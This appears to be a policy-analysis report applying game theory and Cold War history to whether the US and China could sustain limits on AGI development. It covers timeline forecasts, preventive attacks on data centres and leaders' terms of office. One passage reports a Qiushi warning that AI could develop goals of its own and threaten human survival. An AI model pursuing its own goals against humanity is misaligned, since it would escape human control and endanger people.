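The average prediction on the forecasting site Metaculus in February was a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually everything would arrive before 2028. The forecasters behind this update belong to the AI Futures Project, which also wrote Plan A.

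The table converts these forecasts into rough discount factors, using the average hazard up to each forecast's first date.

| Forecast | Hazard per year | δ with a 3-month lag | δ with a 1-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | 0.02 | above 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Metaculus | 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Lifland and colleagues, 35% | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Lifland and colleagues, 65% | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.40 |

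Only the last forecast brings δ below 0.5, and only with a one-year lag. Lifland and colleagues also assume that nobody deliberately slows down much, so an effective agreement would make the hazard lower than their figures suggest.

Their forecast changed quickly. In August the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a 50% chance that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. By November all of them thought it would probably arrive in 2027. The main reason was a study by METR, a group that tests AI models. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

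METR also measures the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. METR previously estimated that this length doubled every seven months, but *METR Time Horizons* puts the newer pace at tenfold a year, or a doubling about every 3.6 months. If models could handle 20-hour tasks today, they would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in two years at the newer pace and in almost four years at the older one. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the skills relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

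Such extrapolations may not describe real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task length was 33 times what models achieved at OpenAI and 41 times what they achieved at Google.

Cautious forecasts have also been wrong. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and AI experts had mostly underestimated progress, while company leaders had slightly overestimated it. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics in about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. This is a reason to expect AGI sooner than the expert panel did, though success in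 mathematics does not show how soon AI will master everything else.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes the METR findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. In this report's terms, the findings raise estimates of the hazard rate *h* more than estimates of *q*, the chance that a breach wins outright.

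### How short timelines reached Washington

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of an AI race to 2017, when China announced its aim to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars in public money to compete. One official concluded that he was making a sales pitch.

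In 2021 a government commission chaired by Eric Schmidt called for far more military spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration imposed broad chip controls in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Some officials who shaped the controls had come from research groups concerned with catastrophic risks. After ChatGPT, a more specific view spread among policymakers that AGI was imminent and would arrive suddenly, and that the first country to build it would gain lasting dominance. Aschenbrenner's essay brought this view to a wider audience in 2024.

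Transformer attributes much of this to companies that wanted contracts or lighter regulation, but some advocates plainly believed what they said. The chip controls are better evidence of that belief than any speech, because they reduced American companies' sales.

Under Trump, official views of AGI became more divided. His adviser Sriram Krishnan, quoted by Transformer, called the notion that AGI was close harmful and "effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then the White House's AI chief, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. If AGI is not near, selling chips abroad makes more sense than withholding them, and the licensed sales of H200 chips to China fit that view.

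Evidence from autumn 2026 on whether US leaders believed AGI was near is mixed. In September, Trump was calling fears about AI a hoax while his staff debated them, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *ترامب يرى «دجاجة تبيض ذهباً»* (2026). On 29 September he signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented as the start of a new era. Officials now use the new term for all AI, so it is little evidence that they expect machines to surpass people soon. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Trump then created the force under Clayton, his intelligence director, with Vice President JD Vance and Scott Bessent as members. The choice of an intelligence chief suggests concern about security but does not show how soon the administration expects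 AGI.

Some Americans reject limits without expecting AGI soon. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China would sign an agreement and cheat while American companies obeyed the law. They want the United States to move as fast as possible and to protect its hold on chipmaking, which they think could last for years. Their objection is about trust, so longer AGI timelines would not answer it.

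### Does Beijing want to reach AGI first?

China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative of August 2025, aims to spread AI through the economy. Officials want widespread domestic use that they can monitor and steer, according to VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*. The strategy never mentions AGI. But Gong Ke, a Chinese academic quoted in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*, pointed out that it does not mention chips either, and said the government understands the importance of both. Beijing cares about chips, so the document's silence on AGI is only weak evidence that Beijing is indifferent to it.

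The five-year plan of March 2026 includes a promise to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence", quoted in ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, in a passage that also promotes models for particular industries. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues that Beijing sees AGI and wide adoption of AI as mutually reinforcing and is mobilising state bodies, elite laboratories and companies together. The paper also cites official milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. However, the AI+ Initiative's numerical targets for 2027 and 2030 concern how widely people use AI, not how capable it is.

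Spending is another test of Chinese priorities. When Transformer compared the Chinese laboratory Zhipu with OpenAI, Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. But Chinese companies cannot buy all the chips they want, so low spending may instead reflect American controls. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the companies' focus on other kinds of progress to both industry constraints and government policy.

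The lack of a central AGI project is more informative. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) reports no sign of major investment in such a project, and Transformer found no concerted effort to pool China's computing power. A government short of chips and determined to reach AGI first would have an especially strong reason to pool them. A secret project might leave few traces, but China's public policy up to early 2026 looks more like a plan for wide use of AI than a race to AGI.

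The evidence has since become less clear. A later article in The Wire China argues that two strong new models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, surprised people who had mistaken Beijing's interest in adoption for a lack of interest in the frontier. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) notes that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and gives the impression that Chinese companies take AGI seriously but think less about superintelligence. The state may not share these companies' ambitions. In July, Xi was still promoting open-source AI as a public good, though Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* mentions reports that Beijing was considering limits on exports of advanced models. Such limits would suggest that Beijing had begun to see these models as strategic assets.

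If Beijing mainly wants AI to be widely used, a cap on the largest training runs would do little to hinder that goal, and Beijing would have little reason to cheat. Limits on deployment would be much harder for it to accept.

### Beliefs that make themselves true

*How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) summarises a common American argument that the United States should slow down but cannot unless China does, and that China won't. Many people who make this argument to Thompson first admit that they aren't experts on China. If Beijing believes the same about Washington, both race even if each would prefer restraint. Xiao argues that talk of a race makes speed the priority and leads officials to see even precautionary measures as hostile.

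Believing that AGI is near can also bring it closer. Suppose mutual racing is worth 2.5, so δ* is 0.8, and the response lag is one year. Suppose also that the median time to AGI is three years if the two countries race and ten if they hold back. Governments that expect AGI in three years whatever they do have a δ of 0.79, so they race, and AGI arrives about when they expected. Governments that expect it in ten years have a δ of 0.93, so they can hold back, and if they do, their forecast also turns out right. Beliefs can have this effect only if the governments can control the pace, and a small change in the payoffs would remove one of the two outcomes.

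Warnings that AGI is near can lead policymakers to favour either competition or cooperation. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants advised a fictional president after learning that China planned to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Participants who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response, while those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. This evidence comes from only six runs.

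If a warning raises the payoff for racing alone from 5 to 8, δ*, the minimum discount factor that can sustain mutual restraint, rises from 0.5 to 0.71. If the warning also convinces both governments that racing by either or both of them would immediately lower each one's payoff by 1.5, δ* returns to 0.5. With these payoffs, a warning therefore helps restraint only if it raises the expected harm by more than half as much as it raises the expected prize.

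On 16 November the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could develop goals of its own and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The article shows more concern about the danger, but it did not call for slowing down, so it does not show any willingness to accept limits.

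### When only one side expects AGI soon

Suppose Washington expects AGI in about three years and Beijing in about ten. With a one-year lag, their discount factors are 0.79 and 0.93. The agreement depends on the country with the weaker incentive to keep it, here Washington, but both discount factors are above 0.5, the minimum needed to sustain cooperation with the usual payoffs.

Because of this difference, the United States would need a payoff of at least 1.8 a round to keep an agreement, while China would need only 1.3, so China might have to concede more. China might also resist intrusive inspections against a danger it considered remote, or suspect that the American warnings were a ploy to hold it back.

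A disagreement about a fixed date is riskier. If the United States is sure that AGI will end the game after round ten and China expects no particular end, a patient United States does best to comply for nine rounds and cheat in the tenth. Restraint would last for years but fail when a breach mattered most. If China knew what the Americans believed, it would expect them to cheat in the tenth round and would have reason to cheat in the ninth, even if it thought they were wrong about AGI. Restraint can therefore start to unravel even when only one government believes the forecast.

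China may also become convinced that AGI is near. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, said in December 2025 that he was glad China did not seem convinced about AGI, because a latecomer has to pay more to catch up and "dangerous outcomes are very possible" (quoted in ChinaTalk). If Beijing came to share Washington's timeline after signing a cap, its δ would fall from 0.93 to 0.79, which the agreement could survive. The agreement would be in much more danger if Beijing also decided that AGI was decisive and that the cap had locked in an American lead. Americans who want Beijing to take the risks of AGI seriously therefore have to consider that they may also convince it of AGI's power. A government that feared such a late change of mind might even consider a preventive attack.

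## What did Cold War governments do when they saw a closing window?

A state makes a preventive attack because it expects to be in a worse position later. The political scientist Jack Levy, who analysed this motive in a 1987 article, distinguished it from pre-emption, in which a state strikes because it thinks an enemy attack is on the way. American officials discussed preventive attacks on both the Soviet Union and China during the Cold War, and the records show how they reasoned when they thought their position would worsen.

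### Windows of opportunity and vulnerability

In *Causes of War* (1999), Stephen Van Evera used "window of opportunity" to mean a fading chance to attack and "window of vulnerability" to mean a growing weakness in defence. A single shift in power can produce both. In 1950, American planners expected their chance of defeating the Soviet Union with limited losses to disappear just as American cities came within reach of Soviet bombs.

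Van Evera thought that windows tempt states to fight early. They also make agreements harder, because a declining state doubts that its rival will keep its word once the rival is stronger. In a 1984 article, Richard Ned Lebow had been sceptical that states really act on such windows. Levy thought the preventive motive was one influence among several and did not lead to war by itself.

### When no bargain is possible

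War is wasteful, so two states should both do better by agreeing on roughly what each would expect to get from fighting. Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), worked out when a coming shift in power makes such an agreement impossible. Two states divide a benefit worth 1 in every round. Either can instead fight, which settles the division for good but destroys part of the value. One state is rising and cannot bind itself not to use its strength later. No bargain can hold if

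δM₁(*t* + 1) − M₁(*t*) > B − [M₁(*t*) + M₂(*t*)].

B is the present value of the whole benefit. M₁ is what the rising state can secure by fighting in a given round, and M₂ is what the declining state can secure by doing so. The left side measures how far power shifts in one round, and the right side is what the two states save by not fighting.

Suppose δ is 0.9, so B is 10, and war destroys 20% of the value. The declining state would have a 70% chance of winning a war today but 30% from the next round on. Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 10 = 5.6 to the declining state and 2.4 to the rising one, so the right side is 2. In the next round, fighting will be worth 5.6 to the rising state, so the left side is 0.9 × 5.6 − 2.4 = 2.64. This is more than 2, so no bargain can hold. The most the rising state can offer is the whole benefit now and whatever it could not take by force later. That is worth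 1 + 0.9 × 4.4 = 4.96 to the declining state, less than the 5.6 it expects from fighting now.

The speed of the shift makes a large difference. If the same shift came in three equal steps, the declining state could keep the whole benefit for three rounds, and the best offer would rise to 5.92. Limits on AI that slowed a shift in power could therefore remove a reason for war, even if they did not change the final balance of power.

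Patience has the opposite effect to the one it has under grim trigger. The table keeps the original sudden shift and changes only δ.

| δ | Value of fighting now | Best offer the rising state can make | Declining state's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.12 | 1.44 | accept |
| 0.70 | 1.87 | 2.03 | accept |
| 0.90 | 5.60 | 4.96 | fight |
| 0.95 | 11.20 | 9.36 | fight |

The switch comes at a discount factor (δ) of about 0.79. An impatient government takes the good terms available today, while a patient one worries about the later rounds in which it will be weak. A government with a long horizon may therefore cooperate reliably in a stable rivalry but become dangerous when it expects to fall behind permanently.

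War's destructiveness limits this effect. In Powell's model, if war would destroy at least half of the value at stake, no shift in power is large enough to justify it, however patient the declining state is. A nuclear exchange would surely destroy that much, so in the model a nuclear-armed state's rival has a reason to attack only if it expects to escape most of the retaliation.

In *Over the Horizon* (2017), David Edelstein drew a related conclusion from history, that established powers often cooperate with rising ones because the gains from trade or diplomacy are immediate while the danger is distant and uncertain. A rising power that takes the long view also has reason to cooperate, because it does not want to provoke opposition before it is strong. Decades of American trade with China fit this pattern. If American leaders came to believe that China would have AGI in three years, the danger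 would no longer be distant, and even a short-sighted government would have to consider it.

### The American debate, 1945 to 1954

The Soviet atomic test of August 1949 ended the American nuclear monopoly, and American officials expected to lose their lead as well. Marc Trachtenberg's *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) shows that many of them, especially in the Air Force, took the idea of preventive war seriously. NSC 68, a secret strategy paper of April 1950, estimated that the Soviet Union would have 200 bombs by mid-1954. It considered an American first strike but advised against it, on the grounds that an atomic attack probably would not make Moscow surrender or stop the Soviet army from overrunning much of Eurasia, and that many Americans would find it repugnant.

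That August, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews publicly suggested starting a war to compel peace, and the administration disowned his speech. Days later the Air Force suspended Major General Orvil Anderson, the head of its Air War College, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic bases in a week if ordered to. President Truman said on the radio that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

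Officials kept considering preventive war after Truman left office. In September 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to Dulles that an unending arms race might force them to consider whether "our duty to future generations did not require us to initiate war" at the best moment. This is an example of Powell's paradox, because concern for future generations was the argument for fighting. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff proposed that the government consider deliberately bringing on a war before the Soviet Union had a large thermonuclear arsenal. Eisenhower turned against the idea. That June he asked senior officers what they would do with a victory that left ruin and starvation from the Elbe to Vladivostok, and by the end of the year official policy rejected preventive war.

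The United States rearmed rather than launch a preventive war, and its military spending more than tripled between 1950 and 1953. Trachtenberg argued that the changing military balance still affected policy. American leaders avoided widening the Korean War in the winter of 1950–51, when they felt weak, and became more willing to threaten escalation after the build-up. A government that sees a closing window may therefore act forcefully without attacking. For limits on AI, the most likely equivalent is a crash programme to develop it.

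### China's bomb, 1963 and 1964

President Kennedy feared that a Chinese bomb would transform Asia and might make China more aggressive. In July 1963 his envoy Averell Harriman was in Moscow to negotiate a ban on most nuclear tests. Kennedy told him to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev was not interested. American officials also considered air strikes, sabotage and raids by commandos from Taiwan.

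William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed these discussions in a 2000 article, *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*. A State Department planner, Robert Johnson, concluded in 1964 that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance enough to justify the risks of an attack. American intelligence might not have found every important site, and China could rebuild, so an attack would probably only delay its nuclear program. In September, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. They again considered joint action with Moscow, but the Soviet ambassador showed no interest.

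China tested its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964. Seven weeks earlier, American intelligence had judged that China would probably not test one until after the end of the year. Analysts had also expected the bomb to use plutonium, but it used uranium. A strike based on these assessments could have missed important facilities.

### Missile defence and the window of vulnerability

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 is the best Cold War example of restraint in a technology that was still developing. Planners feared that a country with good missile defences might strike first and then shoot down the few missiles its enemy had left. The treaty allowed each side two defensive sites with 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. The treaty also banned the development and testing of defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land-based launchers.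 It had no expiry date, so neither side faced a known last round, though either could leave on six months' notice.

Breaking the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty would have taken years, because a national missile defence needed huge radars that were slow to build. Satellites could photograph these radars, and the other side could counter the defence more cheaply by adding warheads. When American intelligence found an illegal radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, the United States protested but stayed in the treaty. The Soviet Union admitted the breach in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew to build defences against smaller nuclear powers.

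The 1972 agreements did not limit how many warheads a missile could carry. The United States was ahead in multiple warheads and wanted to keep its lead, and satellite images could not show what was inside a missile's nose cone. The Soviet Union soon caught up. By the late 1970s Paul Nitze and other American critics of détente were warning of a window of vulnerability, in which accurate Soviet missiles with many warheads could destroy most of America's roughly 1,000 land-based missiles in their silos. They argued that the president would then have to choose between giving in and starting a nuclear exchange that would destroy cities on both sides.

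The United States responded with new weapons, including the MX missile, which President Carter planned to shuttle among thousands of shelters. In 1983 a commission under Brent Scowcroft pointed out that the silos were much less important because an attacker would also have to deal with submarines and bombers. The Soviet Union probably did not have the opportunity that Americans had spent years arming against. Pavel Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) uses Soviet documents to argue that Soviet missiles had not been accurate enough for the attack Nitze feared.

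Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, draws on the nuclear rivalry of the late 1950s and early 1960s to argue for a new détente based on AI arms control. The record of 1972 suggests that such limits would last longest where a breach is slow and visible. Large data centres, like the radars, are slow to build and hard to hide, while algorithms are more like the warheads, which could be concealed.

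### Why leaders held back

Fear of nuclear retaliation cannot explain all these decisions, because the Soviet Union had few bombs in 1950 and China had none in 1964. Conventional war was frightening enough, since a Soviet invasion would have hit America's European allies first, and American bombers needed their bases. In December 1950 the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington after Truman said publicly that the United States was considering using the atomic bomb in Korea.

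Doubt about what an attack would achieve mattered at least as much. In Powell's model, fighting settles the division permanently, but Eisenhower and Robert Johnson doubted that a real attack would. Eisenhower saw no way to govern what would be left of the Soviet Union, and Johnson expected China to restart its nuclear program.

Moral objections are harder to weigh because leaders have reasons to profess them, but they also came up in private. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Robert Kennedy compared a surprise air strike on Cuba to Pearl Harbor. Since the likely harm, doubt and principle were all reasons not to attack in these cases, nobody can say whether principle alone would have been enough.

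Other states have attacked before a window closed. Japan attacked the United States in 1941, when an American oil embargo was about to leave its navy short of fuel. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger and better-hidden nuclear programme. The three American decisions during the Cold War show that leaders can see a closing window and choose not to attack, but they are too few to show how often leaders will do so.

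### Would governments attack to stop a rival's AGI?

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) applied this theory to AI. They considered how large and fast a shift in power leaders expect, how well an attack would work, how much it would harm the attacker, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. After examining three scenarios, they judged the probability of war low, but thought a state more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

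That second finding applies to the United States between 1945 and 1949, when it had a nuclear monopoly and did not attack the Soviet Union. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a state with AGI might have a far easier way to stop its rival than invasion or atomic bombing.

The risk depends heavily on what leaders believe. A later version of the study, quoted by Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430*, puts the risk highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first country's lead to last. Slow diffusion through the economy and armed forces would lower the risk, as the three-step example above suggests. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw a dilemma for people who advise governments, since persuading leaders that AI is immensely powerful could make them readier to attack.

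Delaney is more pessimistic in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* He thinks a country that alone developed superintelligence would be more likely than not to gain a decisive advantage, after which nobody could hold it to its promises. Its rivals might be happy with a share of the new wealth, but they could not be sure of getting it, so they would have a reason to attack first. One reader replied that the chance of a decisive advantage was below 10%. They disagree about the size of the shift, which is the left side of Powell's inequality.

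The idea of an attack has already entered public debate. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, urges American officials to run an exercise on when and how they might step in to prevent a Chinese AGI. Its author, Jacob Stokes, said at an event in September that the options ranged from diplomacy and cyber operations to physical strikes on data centres, according to the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026). Stokes conceded that strikes could lead to full-scale war, and the arms analyst William Hartung called the idea reckless. Hu Xijin, a former editor of China's *Global Times*, wrote that China should treat such an attack as a declaration of war and retaliate against targets in the American homeland. He said his aim was deterrence. Neither Stokes nor Hu speaks for a government, and preparing an exercise is very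 different from planning an attack.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes it as hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. It also predicts that many policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But it argues that a government might take the risk if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself, much as Kennedy risked nuclear war over Cuba.

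### A shift that is hard to see and hard to stop

The United States could use satellites to photograph China's test site in 1964 and count Soviet silos in the 1970s. Satellites can also photograph data centres, and Delaney thinks analysts can use the images to estimate computing capacity, but not to learn which algorithms are running or what an unreleased model can do. Spies may find out some of this. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that China could probably follow technical progress inside American projects, because American security is too weak to prevent it. A secretive Chinese project might be harder for Washington to follow.

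AI may also lack a clear threshold like the first nuclear test. CNAS warns that AGI's arrival may be neither distinct nor observable. Without such an event, a government has no obvious deadline for attacking, which should favour delay. But it could also imagine a deadline that does not exist, as Americans did in the late 1970s, or discover a real one too late to negotiate.

Destroying an AI programme would be harder than destroying a reactor. Individual data centres are vulnerable. Iranian drones damaged three of Amazon's in the Middle East in March 2026, as Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* recounts. But *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Engineers could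 also keep copies of a finished model in many places, and those who survived an attack would still know how to build another.

A strike would therefore probably only delay the shift in power, as Robert Johnson expected in 1964. In the numerical example, delaying the shift by one round raises the best bargain the declining state can get from 4.96 to 5.46, a gain equal to half of one round's benefit. That could justify a cheap and deniable cyberattack, but hardly a war. A closing AI window is therefore more likely to lead to sabotage than to bombing, and sabotage could destroy an agreement on limits just as completely if the victim treated it as a breach.

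Governments can discourage attacks by making their AI industries harder to cripple. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States build this resilience whatever the pace of progress. Burdette and Demelash, in the later version of their study, suggest dispersing, hardening and duplicating data centres. This would complicate arms control, however, because inspectors can count chips more easily in a few large buildings than in many protected ones. Dispersal would also undermine Plan A, which relies on each country being able to destroy the other's compute.

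## Do leaders' terms, elections and regime type set a state's horizon?

The people who decide whether to break an agreement may leave office before the other side responds. Donald Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029, and the US Constitution bars him from being elected again. Xi Jinping has no fixed end date, because China's legislature removed the two-term limit on the presidency in March 2018 and his more powerful post, general secretary of the Communist Party, never had a formal limit. The party will hold its next congress in autumn 2027, when it could give Xi, then 74, a fourth term as its leader.

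### A leader's discount factor and a state's

A leader who cared only about payoffs received in office would treat leaving as the end of the game. If China needed a year to respond to a breach, an American president like that, whose term ended on 20 January 2029, could cheat at any time after 20 January 2028 and leave office before China responded. If China needed three months, the president would have to wait until late October 2028. Beijing would know this, so the agreement could unravel backwards from either date.

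Few leaders care so little about what follows them, and modest concern is enough to change the result. With the usual payoffs and a δ of 0.9, a breach in the last round before leaving office gains 2, while the permanent race that follows reduces the country's later payoffs by 18 in present value. A departing president will therefore comply if he gives those later payoffs at least one ninth of the weight he gives today's. With a δ of 0.7, the later loss is only 4.7, so the required weight rises to at least 43%.

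Parties, armed forces and government departments also outlast leaders. A party that hopes to win the next election has a reason to stop its president from wrecking a useful agreement, and officials can delay or leak a secret programme. But some of these organisations may want to race. Oye found that weapons makers and defence planners resisted cancelling weapons.

A state's horizon also depends on whether the next leader will keep the agreement. Suppose that each round lasts a year, δ is 0.9, and a new president takes office every fourth round and may abandon the agreement permanently. In the last round before an inauguration, cheating is worthwhile only if the chance that the new president will abandon the agreement is above about 73%. Ordinary uncertainty about an election would not put the chance that high, but a clear favourite who had promised to withdraw might. The Anti-Ballistic Missile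 Treaty survived five changes of American president, but George W. Bush withdrew from it after the sixth.

### Terms that overlap

Conconi and Sahuguet (2009), in *Policymakers' Horizon and the Sustainability of International Cooperation*, studied a prisoner's dilemma between two permanent countries run by temporary leaders. In an earlier version, *Re-election Incentives and the Sustainability of International Cooperation*, the two countries' leaders serve staggered terms, and full cooperation is possible only if they can win re-election.

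A simplified game shows why staggering leaders' terms matters. Each leader serves two rounds and cares only about the payoffs in those rounds. If both leaders take office together, they race in their second round because they have no later rounds at stake. They therefore race in the first round too, and each country gets a payoff of 1 per round.

If the terms are staggered, every round pairs a newcomer with a leader who is about to leave. The departing leader still races. But a newcomer can accept 0 this round to get 5 the next, provided the next newcomer shows restraint only towards leaders who showed it in their own first round. When δ is at least 0.25, this is worth at least as much as getting 1 in both rounds. The countries take turns racing alone and average 2.5 per round, well above 1 but below the 3 they would get from mutual restraint. In an AI agreement, this arrangement would let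 every leader breach once without punishment, which would be intolerable if a single breach could be decisive.

A leader who can be re-elected has no known last round. Suppose voters always re-elect a leader who keeps the agreement and always dismiss one who breaks it. A leader who cares only about payoffs received in office then chooses between 3 in every round and 5 once, and complies if δ is at least 0.4. A leader with a job for life complies only if δ is at least 0.5, because that leader still receives payoffs after a breach. Conconi and Sahuguet likewise found that leaders who can lose their jobs may cooperate more easily than leaders who cannot. If voters re-elected compliant leaders only 80% of the time, however, the threshold would rise from 0.4 to 0.5, eliminating the advantage.

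Elections can also damage cooperation if voters judge leaders mainly by recent events. The two leaders may then collude to win re-election at their countries' expense, for instance by letting each other cheat just before an election. Term limits can help in that case, because a leader who cannot run again has no reason to collude.

### Does the fear of losing office discipline leaders?

A later model assumes that leaders care about their country even after they leave. In *Electoral Incentives, Term Limits, and the Sustainability of Peace* (2017), by Conconi, Sahuguet and Zanardi, leaders receive the country's payoffs whether or not they are in power, plus a personal benefit *Z* for each round in office. If voters are perfectly strict, the critical discount factor for a leader who can keep running is

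(T − R)/(T − P + *Z*).

With the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs and a value of staying in office (*Z*) of 4, cooperation can be sustained if a leader who faces reelection has a discount factor, the weight placed on future payoffs, of at least 0.25. The minimum rises to 0.5 for a leader in a final term, whom voters can no longer punish by denying another term, and for an autocrat whose hold on office is secure. For a president in the first of two terms, it falls between the two values.

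An agreement needs both sides, so whether it lasts depends on the higher of their two thresholds. Trump is in his final term and Xi faces no voters, so both would have a threshold of 0.5. Americans could lower their side's threshold in November 2028 by electing a president who could run again, but this would not help because Xi's would still be 0.5.

The model also assumes that voters punish leaders who break the peace. American voters might instead reward a president for beating China to a breakthrough, in which case an approaching election would make cheating more attractive.

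The model grew out of evidence on war. In *Democratic peace and electoral accountability* (2014), Conconi, Sahuguet and Zanardi combined data on term limits in 177 countries from 1816 to 2001 with records of conflicts between them. Their follow-up, *Electoral Incentives, Term Limits and the Sustainability of Peace* (2015), used these data to estimate the chance that two countries would have a militarised dispute in a given year.

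| Pair of countries | Chance of a dispute per year |
|---|---|
| Two democracies without term limits | 0.16% |
| Two democracies, at least one leader in a first term | 0.24% |
| Two democracies, at least one leader in a final term | 0.53% |
| Two autocracies | 0.57% |
| One democracy and one autocracy | 0.63% |

In pairs of democracies, the rate of military clashes more than doubles between leaders' first and final terms. This is better evidence than a comparison of countries with and without term limits, because those countries may differ in many other ways. But the finding covers only democracies, so it does not show how much Trump's final term matters for relations with China. It may also apply less to AI restraint, because voters can see a military clash but might never learn of a secret training run.

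Final terms may also weaken threats. The 2015 paper cites research by Haynes, who found that in disputes started by presidential democracies since the Second World War, targets were more likely to resist lame-duck presidents. If Beijing doubted that a departing president would respond to a breach, the agreement could fail even if that president did not want to cheat.

### Punishing the leader instead of the country

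*Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments* (McGillivray and Smith, 2000) proposes a variation on grim trigger. After a breach, the injured country refuses to cooperate while the leader who cheated stays in power, and resumes cooperation with a successor. This gives citizens a reason to replace that leader, even if they wanted the breach.

Their example sets T, R, P and S at 4, 3, 2 and 1, so ordinary grim trigger requires a δ of at least 0.5. If each leader values office at 10 a round, the requirement falls to 1/11, or about 0.09, because a leader who cheats to gain 1 risks losing a job worth far more.

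Threatening to withhold cooperation until a leader is removed works only if citizens in both countries can remove their leaders without losing too much themselves. With the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs and a discount factor (δ) of 0.9, citizens would give up as many as 18 payoff points to restore cooperation. If they would lose more than that by removing a leader, they will put up with the punishment, and the threat deters no better than ordinary grim trigger. Chinese citizens have no election in which to replace Xi, and American voters cannot threaten to vote Trump out because he cannot run again.

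Leader-specific punishment could still make it easier to resume cooperation after a leader leaves office. McGillivray and Smith describe how Gulf states cut economic ties with Jordan over its refusal to enforce sanctions on Iraq. When King Hussein died in February 1999, they quickly offered support to his son, although Jordan's policies had hardly changed. If Trump broke an AI agreement, China could similarly offer his successor a fresh start in 2029, but the change of president would not undo any technological lead the United States had gained from the breach.

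### Do autocrats look further ahead?

One view is that Xi can be patient because he does not face voters. If he has a 5% chance of losing power each year and discounts the future by another 5%, his δ with a one-year lag is about 0.90, even if he cares only about his time in office.

The opposite view is that autocrats fear removal, which may bring prison or death, and that few laws hold them to their promises. Xi has removed many senior officers, including, in 2025, He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the body that commands the armed forces. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether such purges show confidence or fear. But fear of removal alone would push Xi's δ below 0.5 only if he saw about a 47% chance of losing power within a year.

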